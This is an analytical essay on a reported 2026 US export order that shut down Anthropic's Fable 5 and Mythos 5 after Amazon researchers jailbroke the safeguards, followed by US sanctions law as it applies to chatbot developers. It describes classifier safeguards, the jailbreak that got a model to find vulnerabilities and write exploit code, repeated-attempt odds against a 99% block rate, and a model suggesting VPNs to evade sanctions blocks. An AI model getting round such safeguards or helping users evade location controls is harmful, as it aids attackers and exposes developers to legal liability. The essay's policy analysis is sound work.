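Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was open to the public and depended much more on model-level safeguards. Classifiers blocked its answers to requests that touched on high-risk areas such as biology or cybersecurity, and usually passed those requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

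Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a user who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only harmless material. The company warned at launch that it probably could not make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

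Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of this, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had several tense calls with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, which summarises reporting by Politico, says his arguments did not move the officials.

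Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence to send either model out of the United States, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person inside the United States, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The requirement also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees and had no end date. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

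The EAR's definition of a foreign person excludes permanent residents, so the order was somewhat narrower than Anthropic's phrase "any foreign national" suggests. This made little practical difference, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, and kept its other models running.

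### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the government's side in a post on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. Officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon was plainly serious, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate.

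Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. A committee member asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler would not confirm the report and said the order came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. The department does not appear to have published an evaluation, so outsiders cannot check this part of its case.

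Anthropic called the flaw narrow and tried to reproduce Amazon's results on other models. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities it had seen as minor and previously known. Over 80 security specialists, including senior figures at Nvidia and Adobe, backed the company in an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

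Anthropic's comparison is the most detailed public evidence from either side, although the company had a great deal to lose. It suggests that the results in Amazon's report would have given an attacker nothing new, but it does not prove that the same technique would have failed on harder targets. The best test would be to try the technique on vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find without safeguards but GPT-5.5 cannot. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but did not describe such a test.

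On 12 June, officials therefore knew of a gap in the safeguards on a model that was exceptionally good at hacking, and may not have known how large the gap was. That was a good reason to act quickly, but a weaker one for barring every foreign user after a day of calls if ordinary models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the flaw. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter did not explain the national security concern in detail. This statement and Sacks's account could both be true, since Amodei may have refused to withdraw a popular product over a flaw he considered trivial. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick when the department had first raised its concerns and whether it had given Anthropic a chance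 to remedy them (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

The jailbreak may not have been the only motive for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, which could have let China copy the model through distillation. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this concern when discussing the jailbreak, and that it blocks access from inside China. Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* reported that other observers suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection.

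### Section 4817 and the missing identification

One of the two authorities Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which concerns emerging and foundational technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The U.S. Code directs the Commerce Secretary to control "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Agencies identifying a technology under subsection (a) must consider how far it has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment. When Congress passed the law, Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) described this as an "interagency, regular order process" that BIS would lead.

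Kessler told the House committee that the Anthropic order had not gone through interagency review and that none was required. He said BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy departments on licence applications but does not necessarily do so before sending an is-informed letter.

The government's best argument is that section 4817(b)(1) expressly allows "interim controls", including informing a person that a licence is required. Such controls would be of little use in an emergency if the agencies first had to complete a long public process. But the wording still limits them to technology that the agencies have identified. Under this reading, they can still cover the period after the agencies identify a technology and before they publish a permanent rule. The House members asked Lutnick on what basis the department could bypass the process, if it had done so.

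Commerce could reply that BIS asked for public comments on AI as a possible emerging technology in November 2018. But that notice listed broad fields, such as computer vision and speech processing, and did not identify any of them for control, so it would be hard to treat as a finding about two models released in 2026.

The definition of "technology" is also a difficulty, because it covers only information that is necessary for some item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter identified no item for which the two models were necessary. The government could have named software for conducting cyberattacks, but it would then have had to explain why access to the whole model conveyed the necessary information.

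### A rule about listed countries, applied to everyone

The other authority, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" of an item when there is an unacceptable risk of its use in, or diversion to, military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick cited this risk.

A model that can find and exploit software flaws would be useful to a foreign intelligence service, and Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives BIS's concern a factual basis. The difficulty is the order's scope, which covered a French hospital, a Japanese student and a Canadian programmer regardless of what they wanted to do, even though their countries are not on the list. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not explain which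 military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The government could reasonably reply that the risk is "diversion", in which an adversary gets access by posing as someone else. A Chinese intelligence officer could easily evade a rule based on the customer's stated country by using a front company in Singapore or an account registered to someone in France. Anthropic already blocked access from China, so an order limited to users there would have changed little.

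This argument would justify some licence requirements outside the listed countries. But if it justified requiring a licence for every foreign user, it would also justify requiring one for American users, which the order did not do, because an adversary could pose as an American or recruit one. A requirement that covers every foreign user of a product is hard to describe as one for "specific exports". A narrower order could have covered accounts with signs of a connection to a listed country, or customers whose owners Anthropic had not checked. Anthropic might have needed time to build such checks, but the government could have kept the model available on the condition that Anthropic temporarily restrict cybersecurity tasks.

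Both authorities also depend on the contested assumption that access to a hosted model is an export. Even if a court had accepted this, the government would have had to defend the order's scope and the missing identification.

### How the government lifted the order

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Anthropic could provide the model to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

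Mythos 5, the less restricted model, returned first, but it had the stronger access control. Officials could examine a list of approved organisations, attached to the letter as Annex A, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Lutnick had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that he kept the right to change the scope of the requirement. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the government's request.

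Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. The letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), says that a licence is "no longer required" for exports or deemed exports of either model. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 also returned, but Anthropic still offered it only to selected organisations and was discussing wider access with the government.

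According to Spencer Fane, the withdrawal letter records three commitments by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

Anthropic's own announcement was more specific. The company promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks, set up dedicated research teams and provide computing power for government tests.

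Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The commitments are voluntary in form, but Anthropic made them while the government was blocking its most advanced products. It could lose access to foreign customers again if officials decide it has broken them.

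### What the new classifier fixed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many.

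A 99 percent block rate is high for a single attempt, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If the classifier missed exactly 1 percent of attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

The real chance is probably lower because Anthropic's stated rate is above 99 percent, attempts with the same technique may fail for the same reason, and monitoring could lead the company to close the account. The figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, so it is not evidence about new jailbreaks.

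Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its results, so this is Anthropic's account of a government assessment. If the account is accurate, it weakens the government's case, because the department's own specialists thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed. But safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a gap serious enough to alarm officials.

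When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found in tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration, so the fix may not stop a user from getting those results. Its value is in keeping users from using the technique to access Fable 5's greater abilities, if that was ever possible.

Anthropic proposed a system for scoring jailbreaks so that developers and officials could judge future ones more consistently. It is drafting the system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, using four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A shared score would have made the June dispute clearer but might not have resolved it. Anthropic believed the jailbreak added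 almost nothing to existing tools, while Sacks believed it unlocked a cyberweapon, so they would have disagreed on the first criterion.

### Challenging an export order in court

One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington, DC on 23 June. Legion's development team included Canadian nationals working from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could permanently lose ground to competitors. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek to block it while the case proceeded.

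MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The APA, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency, generally requires agencies to invite public comment on new rules and lets courts strike down decisions that are arbitrary or lack adequate evidence. But ECRA, at section 4821 in the U.S. Code, exempts most functions under the act from those parts of the APA. Legion therefore could not rely on the APA to argue that the jailbreak was too minor to justify the order.

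A challenger can still argue that Commerce clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave it. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington found that a Chinese textile company on the Entity List was unlikely to succeed with this kind of claim, because Commerce had not clearly violated the statute. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court stressed that such claims rarely succeed; an ordinary disagreement about what the law means is not enough.

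Under this test, the argument about the missing identification is probably the most promising, because it rests on an express condition in the statute. The argument that model access is not a "release" is persuasive, but it depends more on BIS's regulations and opinions, which the agency could try to reinterpret.

Legion argued under IEEPA that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which the statute bars the government from restricting. But Lutnick had relied on ECRA, and Harvard Law Review notes that the EAR have no equivalent limit. The closest provision is the exclusion for published software, which is hard to apply to a model whose weights are secret.

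Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court therefore never ruled on whether the order was lawful. Courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed order has ended, although they make exceptions when the government could easily repeat it. Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, which would have helped Legion argue for an exception.

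### Free speech and export licences

A challenger could also bring a constitutional claim, since exempting an agency from the APA does not normally prevent courts from hearing one. The best-known precedent is *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, which required an export licence in the 1990s. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him, holding that programmers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing system was a prior restraint because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion without adequate procedural protections.

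The June order had similar weaknesses. Lutnick set no criteria for lifting it and no deadline for reviewing it, and section 4821 restricts judicial review. A court that followed *Bernstein* could find those features especially troubling if it decided that the order restricted speech.

But *Bernstein* is a weak precedent. The appeals court withdrew the panel's ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court recognised code as speech but upheld limits aimed at what the code did. Congress and agencies therefore have more room to regulate what a program does than the ideas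 it expresses.

Anthropic's situation also differed from Bernstein's because he wanted to publish code that other people could read, while Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells access. The panel limited its First Amendment ruling to source code. Model weights are closer to machine-readable code, which the ruling did not cover.

A challenger would probably do better to focus on the models' answers, which are readable text. Foreign citizens abroad generally cannot claim First Amendment rights, but American customers could argue that the order led to their losing information they wanted to receive. The government would reply that it had left Americans free to use the models and that Anthropic chose to disable them for everyone. It would also argue that it was regulating a tool for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. That argument is strong for working attack code but weak for the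 many answers about law, history or cooking that foreign users also lost.

### Nationality as a response to a jailbreak

A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, whatever their citizenship. The order allowed an American criminal to use Fable 5 but not a Canadian programmer at Legion. It stopped both only because Anthropic could not verify their nationality. With reliable nationality checks, Anthropic could have obeyed the order and still offered the model, with its flawed safeguard, to everyone in the United States who was not a foreign person. Such an order therefore does less about the flaw as developers get better at checking nationality.

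The rule also affected people who could help fix the problem. Rozenshtein warned that even a control limited to the weights might exclude researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. Lutnick did not exempt Anthropic's foreign employees until two weeks later, and then only for Mythos 5. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, also lost access.

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that a ban on foreign nationals would exclude most engineers at American laboratories, since up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading ones are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover, though losing even a few specialists could delay a repair.

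They also argue that the order pushed foreign customers towards other suppliers. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and advertised that no border could restrict access to it. Z.ai must have built the model before the order, so the timing mainly shows how quickly competitors could use the shutdown in their marketing. Foreign customers still have a reason to switch. Froman writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that they must choose between American models they could lose at any time and less advanced alternatives that carry their own risks.

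The government can fairly argue that the order worked. Anthropic had apparently declined to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, but within 18 days it had trained a new classifier and promised closer cooperation. According to Swift's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (2026), Kessler told Congress that the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models. The August *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) agreed that the government could not be passive about the new capabilities, but criticised the order's process and lack of transparency.

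The measures that ended the dispute did not depend on users' nationality. The government approved organisations to use Mythos 5 and let their foreign employees use it too. Anthropic changed what Fable 5's classifiers blocked for every user. An order aimed at the flaw would have required Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model until it repaired the safeguard. Almost everyone could have kept using Fable 5 for other work. BIS could have attached this requirement to a licence for foreign users, but its export powers do not cover an American using a model in the United States.

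## Sanctions and the duty not to serve certain people and places

The June order covered two models because officials feared what the models could do. US sanctions depend on who the customer is and where they are, so they apply to every model an American developer offers, including the weakest. Unlike export controls, sanctions can prohibit all dealings with a customer, so a developer may not sell a blocked person even harmless help, such as with writing a poem.

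### People, places and owners

List-based sanctions bar services to listed people even when the services are harmless and unrelated to the reason for the listing. IMG Academy, a sports boarding school in Florida, signed yearly tuition agreements with blocked people tied to a Mexican drug cartel and processed their payments. It agreed to pay $1.72 million over 89 apparent violations, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury’s Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026).

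According to OFAC, US persons who hold blocked property must freeze it and report it within 10 business days. For example, a developer that finds a blocked person has $500 of prepaid API credit should not simply close the account and refund the money.

Territorial sanctions prohibit most trade with a whole place. The US rules on Iran generally forbid supplying goods, technology or services to Iran from the United States, or by a US person anywhere. The ban covers a schoolteacher in Tehran as well as an arms dealer. It depends mainly on where a person normally lives, not on citizenship. An Iranian who has settled in Paris is usually outside the ban, while someone who normally lives in Tehran can remain within it on a trip abroad. The UK's financial sanctions office has no territorial bans this broad, so a British developer with an ordinary customer in Tehran has to consider people on sanctions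 lists and specific trade restrictions instead.

Foreign developers face a different risk, secondary sanctions, which the United States imposes on foreigners even for dealings with no American connection. On 24 August 2026 the government extended one such programme to Iran's technology sector (Davis Polk, *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran*, 2026). A French developer that sold services to an Iranian software company could end up on OFAC's list, and would then lose its American customers and cloud providers.

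The 50 Percent Rule also works through chains of companies. Suppose a blocked person owns half of a holding company, which owns half of a developer's customer. The holding company is blocked, so its entire stake counts, and the customer is blocked too. Yet the blocked person's economic share of the customer is only a quarter:

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

The UK requires more than 50 percent, so neither of these stakes would be enough there without evidence of control. The customer's employees are unlikely to mention any of this in their prompts.

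### Why a refusal classifier cannot do the job

Suppose a blocked person asks a hosted model for a lentil soup recipe. A classifier correctly scores the request as harmless, and the model answers. The developer has still provided a service to a blocked person, which ordinarily violates sanctions. A stricter classifier would not prevent this unless it refused everyone.

Because civil liability is strict, even a small error in account checks can lead to a penalty. In 2019 Apple agreed to pay $466,912 partly because its screening software failed to match "SIS DOO", an app developer in its records, with "SIS d.o.o." on OFAC's list.

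Users sometimes mention where they live, so a classifier that reads conversations can still help. It could flag a message from someone who claims to be in Tehran and prompt a check of the account. It would also flag novelists, emigrants and people asking on behalf of relatives, so it would be a poor basis for automatic refusal.

### The Exodus settlement

The closest precedent for a chatbot involves human customer support. On 16 December 2025, OFAC (2025) announced a settlement with Exodus Movement, a Nebraska company that offers free software for managing cryptocurrency. Between October 2017 and January 2019, its support staff sent 254 replies to users who had said they were in Iran. OFAC counted these replies as the apparent violations, although Exodus did not hold the users' money or process their trades.

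Exodus required every user to accept terms that prohibited using its software in embargoed countries. For much of the period, the company had no practical way to enforce those terms and had not properly told its staff about the restriction. OFAC treated the terms as evidence against Exodus because they showed that the company was generally aware of the law.

The worst replies concerned virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. In 2018 a cryptocurrency exchange that worked with Exodus began blocking connections from Iran. Exodus's chief executive recognised that sanctions were probably the reason, and staff learned of this. Twelve times, staff told users in Iran that US law or sanctions had caused the block but still recommended a VPN. OFAC classed these replies as "egregious", its term for the most serious violations.

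For an egregious violation that a company has not disclosed voluntarily, OFAC starts from the statutory maximum. For the other 242 replies, it used the lowest amount in its penalty schedule, which applies to transactions worth less than $1,000:

12 × $377,700 = $4,532,400

242 × $1,000 = $242,000

$4,532,400 + $242,000 = $4,774,400

The 12 egregious replies made up about 95 percent of the starting figure. OFAC then considered Exodus's small size, its cooperation and the millions of dollars it had since spent on compliance. The settlement was $3,103,360, exactly 65 percent of the starting figure. Exodus may spend $630,000 of that on better sanctions controls instead of paying it to the government.

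Like those support staff, a hosted model answers individual users' questions in writing. OFAC's advice to other companies also suits chatbots. It recommends screening for location using IP addresses and what customers disclose, including when a customer "self-identifies as being from a particular country". A developer whose model receives such a statement and keeps answering would struggle to argue that it had no way of learning the user's location.

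But people read the messages to Exodus, whereas a developer's employees never see most conversations with a model. OFAC would probably find it harder to prove that the developer acted wilfully or recklessly, unless someone reviewed the logs and did nothing. Under OFAC's *Settlement Agreement*, Exodus admitted no violation and OFAC made no finding of fault. No court tested OFAC's reasoning, so the case is good evidence of how the agency thinks but does not bind a judge.

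The VPN advice is the part of the Exodus case that a model could most easily repeat. If a user in Iran asks why a service has stopped working, a helpful model might suggest using a VPN to hide their location. Developers can train a model not to help users evade location blocks. They don't have to ban all discussion of VPNs, since OFAC allows companies to supply some VPN software to Iranians. Exodus's staff got into trouble for recommending VPNs as a way around a sanctions control.

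### What 10,000 users might cost

Suppose a model answers one question from each of 10,000 users who have told it they are in Iran. Assume that no exception applies, the developer does not disclose the matter, and OFAC considers none of the answers egregious. At Exodus's lower rate, the starting figure would be $10 million, and a settlement at the same 65 percent would be $6.5 million.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If every user asked 100 questions and OFAC counted each answer as a violation, the starting figure would be $1 billion. If OFAC counted one violation per user but considered all of them egregious, it would be $3.777 billion.

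Voluntary disclosure could make the figure far smaller. When a company discloses violations that are not egregious, OFAC generally starts its penalty calculation at half the value of each transaction. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$11.8 million penalty for years-long sanctions violations* describes a case in which the statutory maximum was $5.2 billion but this method gave a starting figure of $60.1 million. If the 10,000 users each paid $20 a month for a year, the total would be $2.4 million and the starting figure would be $1.2 million. It is unclear how OFAC would value answers on a free plan.

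Past settlements don't reliably show how much a single violation will cost, because they can also reflect a company's circumstances and conduct. DLA Piper's *OFAC sanctions enforcement in fintech and crypto* (2026) compares Exodus with ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange that had no sanctions programme but was small, had stopped operating and had little money left. KPMG's *U.S. OFAC announces $1.1 million settlement with online brokerage firm* (2026) describes a case in which the company reported itself.

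| Case | Apparent violations | Settlement | Average per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMG Academy | 89 | $1,720,000 | $19,326 |
| Exodus | 254 | $3,103,360 | $12,218 |
| Online brokerage | 481 | $1,110,661 | $2,309 |
| ShapeShift | 17,183 | $750,000 | $44 |

OFAC has not explained whether it would count each chatbot answer, conversation, account or monthly payment as a violation. The Exodus case supports counting answers, because OFAC counted individual support replies there. But a person wrote each of those replies, and counting millions of automated answers the same way would produce penalties far out of proportion to any plausible harm. OFAC would probably settle for an amount that reflected the developer's conduct and size, as it did with ShapeShift. In September 2026 the agency moved its penalty procedures to a new part of its regulations, which Baker McKenzie describes as recording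 existing practice.

### Finished works and new answers

Legion LegalTech relied on the Berman Amendment of 1988 when it argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials". The amendment protects trade in works such as books, films and artworks from sanctions under IEEPA, so an American publisher can sell an existing cookbook to a reader in Tehran. Morgan Lewis' *OFAC signals policy change on holding conferences with sanctioned speakers* (2024) recounts that Congress extended the amendment to newer media in 1994.

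OFAC interprets the exemption narrowly. Its Iran rules, in the text on FindLaw, exclude materials "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions", substantive alterations to existing works, and business consulting. Under that wording, an existing cookbook is exempt but a recipe that a model composes on request is not. Training the model on public sources does not help much. OFAC once decided that drawing on published engineering papers was not enough to make academic talks in Iran exempt.

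OFAC also penalises advice. In September 2026 an individual agreed to pay $1,427,230 in a case that centred on consulting for an Iranian software company, according to the agency's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026). The case also involved dividends and property in Iran, so the payment was not for the consulting alone.

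A developer could argue that OFAC's exclusion of works that do not exist before the transaction has no basis in the statute, which does not contain that requirement. According to Harvard Law Review, Legion's claim about Fable 5 is arguable. In 2020 a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., applied IEEPA's limits to TikTok, which supports extending them to new technology. However, TikTok mostly carried videos and messages made by its users, whereas a model produces its own answers.

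The most relevant appeals decision favours the government. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had marketed planning software and related services to Iranian customers. The court accepted OFAC's position that the exemption does not cover works not yet created. It did so partly by deferring to the agency's interpretation. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so a new challenge would have a better chance. Even so, a tailored answer to a customer's problem looks more like consulting than like a book, and a developer would be unwise to rely on the exemption for a whole chatbot.

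Published model weights fit the wording better, because the file exists before anyone downloads it. The government could reply that weights are not expressive. A Justice Department rule on transfers of sensitive data (eCFR, *Information or informational materials*) limits the same term to "expressive material" and excludes technical and functional data. That rule does not govern OFAC's programmes, but it suggests what the government would argue.

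### Permissions for communications tools

The US government wants ordinary Iranians to be able to communicate despite their government's censorship, so OFAC allows some internet services by general licence, a standing permission that companies can use without applying. The best-known version, General License D-2 of September 2022, no longer applies separately. In May 2024, OFAC moved the licence's terms, with some changes, into section 560.540 of its Iran rules (*Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations*, 2024).

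The section permits services "incident to the exchange of communications over the internet", whether free or paid. Its examples include chat, social media, e-learning, automated translation and web maps, as well as cloud services that support them. A model that translates messages fits easily within these examples. A general chatbot is harder to classify, because "chat" in this list originally meant conversation between people. But someone using a web map or translation tool is also interacting with a program, so developers have a reasonable argument for a broader reading.

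Guidance from OFAC (2024) does not mention AI models, but it covers word-processing and similar productivity software and excludes software for managing a business, such as payroll programs. Every item in a software bundle must qualify. A general-purpose model resembles a bundle because it can both translate a personal letter and plan a factory's payroll. Relying on the permission is therefore much safer for a translation or tutoring product than for an unrestricted model.

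Section 560.540 gives more help to developers whose customers build their own products. Suppose a Turkish company uses an American developer's API to run a translation app with users in Iran. The developer may generally rely on the section if it checks, using the information it ordinarily has, that the Turkish company is not blocked and that the app is of a permitted kind. It need not examine what each Iranian user translates. If the Turkish company sold a payroll assistant instead, the developer would have to consider whether supporting it was a prohibited export.

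The permission does not cover blocked persons, except the Iranian government, which may use only services that are publicly available at no cost. A company loses the permission if it knows, or has reason to know, that a service is intended for an excluded recipient. This knowledge test is more lenient than the strict liability that applies elsewhere, but OFAC still expects companies to take reasonable precautions.

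There are similar permissions for some other embargoed places. OFAC removed the word "personal" from the Iran permission in 2022, but the Ukraine-related rules still refer to "personal communications" in the February 2026 text on CustomsMobile. The case for allowing a chatbot is therefore probably weaker under the Ukraine-related rules.

US policy towards Iran became stricter in 2026. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) lists the permissions the agency had suspended by 8 September, including one for academic exchanges and some online university courses. Section 560.540 is not on the list, but on 10 September the agency adopted a presumption of denial for most individual licence applications concerning Iran. A developer unsure whether its chatbot qualifies under section 560.540 can still ask OFAC for an interpretation, but it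 can no longer expect to resolve the doubt by getting a licence.

### Software that nobody controls

*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) tested whether OFAC can sanction software that has no owner. Tornado Cash was a service that obscured the origin of cryptocurrency by mixing many users' deposits. Much of it consisted of programs on the Ethereum network that even their creators could no longer change or switch off. Treasury alleged that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder billions of dollars. OFAC added it to its sanctions list in 2022, and six users sued.

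The federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for the Tornado Cash users in November 2024. IEEPA lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them. It also rejected the argument that they were a service, calling them more like a tool. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

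Downloaded model weights resemble those programs because the developer no longer controls the copies. *Van Loon* therefore supports the view that people who run downloaded weights are using a tool, and that the original developer is not providing them with a continuing service.

The comparison is weaker on ownership because developers often claim copyright in their weights and license them with conditions, whereas nobody could control the Tornado Cash programs. If OFAC blocked a Chinese laboratory, OFAC could argue that the laboratory still had an interest in weights already on American computers. The laboratory's inability to withdraw those copies would help the users' case, but *Van Loon* does not settle the question. The ruling also binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

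Most importantly, *Van Loon* was about whether OFAC could block the software, not whether an American could supply it to a blocked person. A developer that emails weights to a listed company, or helps it install them, is dealing with that company, so the ruling offers little protection. The people behind a program can also still be prosecuted. Prosecutors charged Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's creators, with conspiring to violate sanctions. In August 2025, a jury could not agree on that charge but convicted him of another.

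Websites that distribute weights have to consider the accounts they provide as well as the files. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, restricted accounts in Iran in 2019 but kept public code available there. It restored full service in January 2021 after OFAC gave it a licence. The same distinction between publishing a file and serving a customer could apply to a site that offers private storage for models.

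### Sanctions on groups that use AI

OFAC also sanctions people for what they do with AI. On 31 December 2024 it listed the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that it accused of working with Russian military intelligence to influence that year's US election. According to the Treasury Department, the group used generative AI to write false stories for a network of at least 100 websites. It also built its own server to run the AI tools so that foreign hosting companies could not shut them down.

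The listing made it illegal for American developers to provide any service to the group, but a group that runs its own models may not need their services. The listing still made it harder for the group to pay for other American services or move money through American banks.

Other listed groups do use commercial services, under false names. *AI and Cyber-Enabled Tools Are Changing Sanctions Compliance Risks* (Shaheen, Connor and colleagues, 2026) describes North Korean agents who used AI tools and stolen identities to get remote technology jobs at American companies. OFAC listed six people and two organisations for helping such schemes in March 2026. An agent posing as a programmer in Ohio could pass a simple name check and ask a model only routine coding questions. The developer would have violated sanctions with no sign of it in the conversation, but its good faith would be a strong reason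 not to impose a large penalty.

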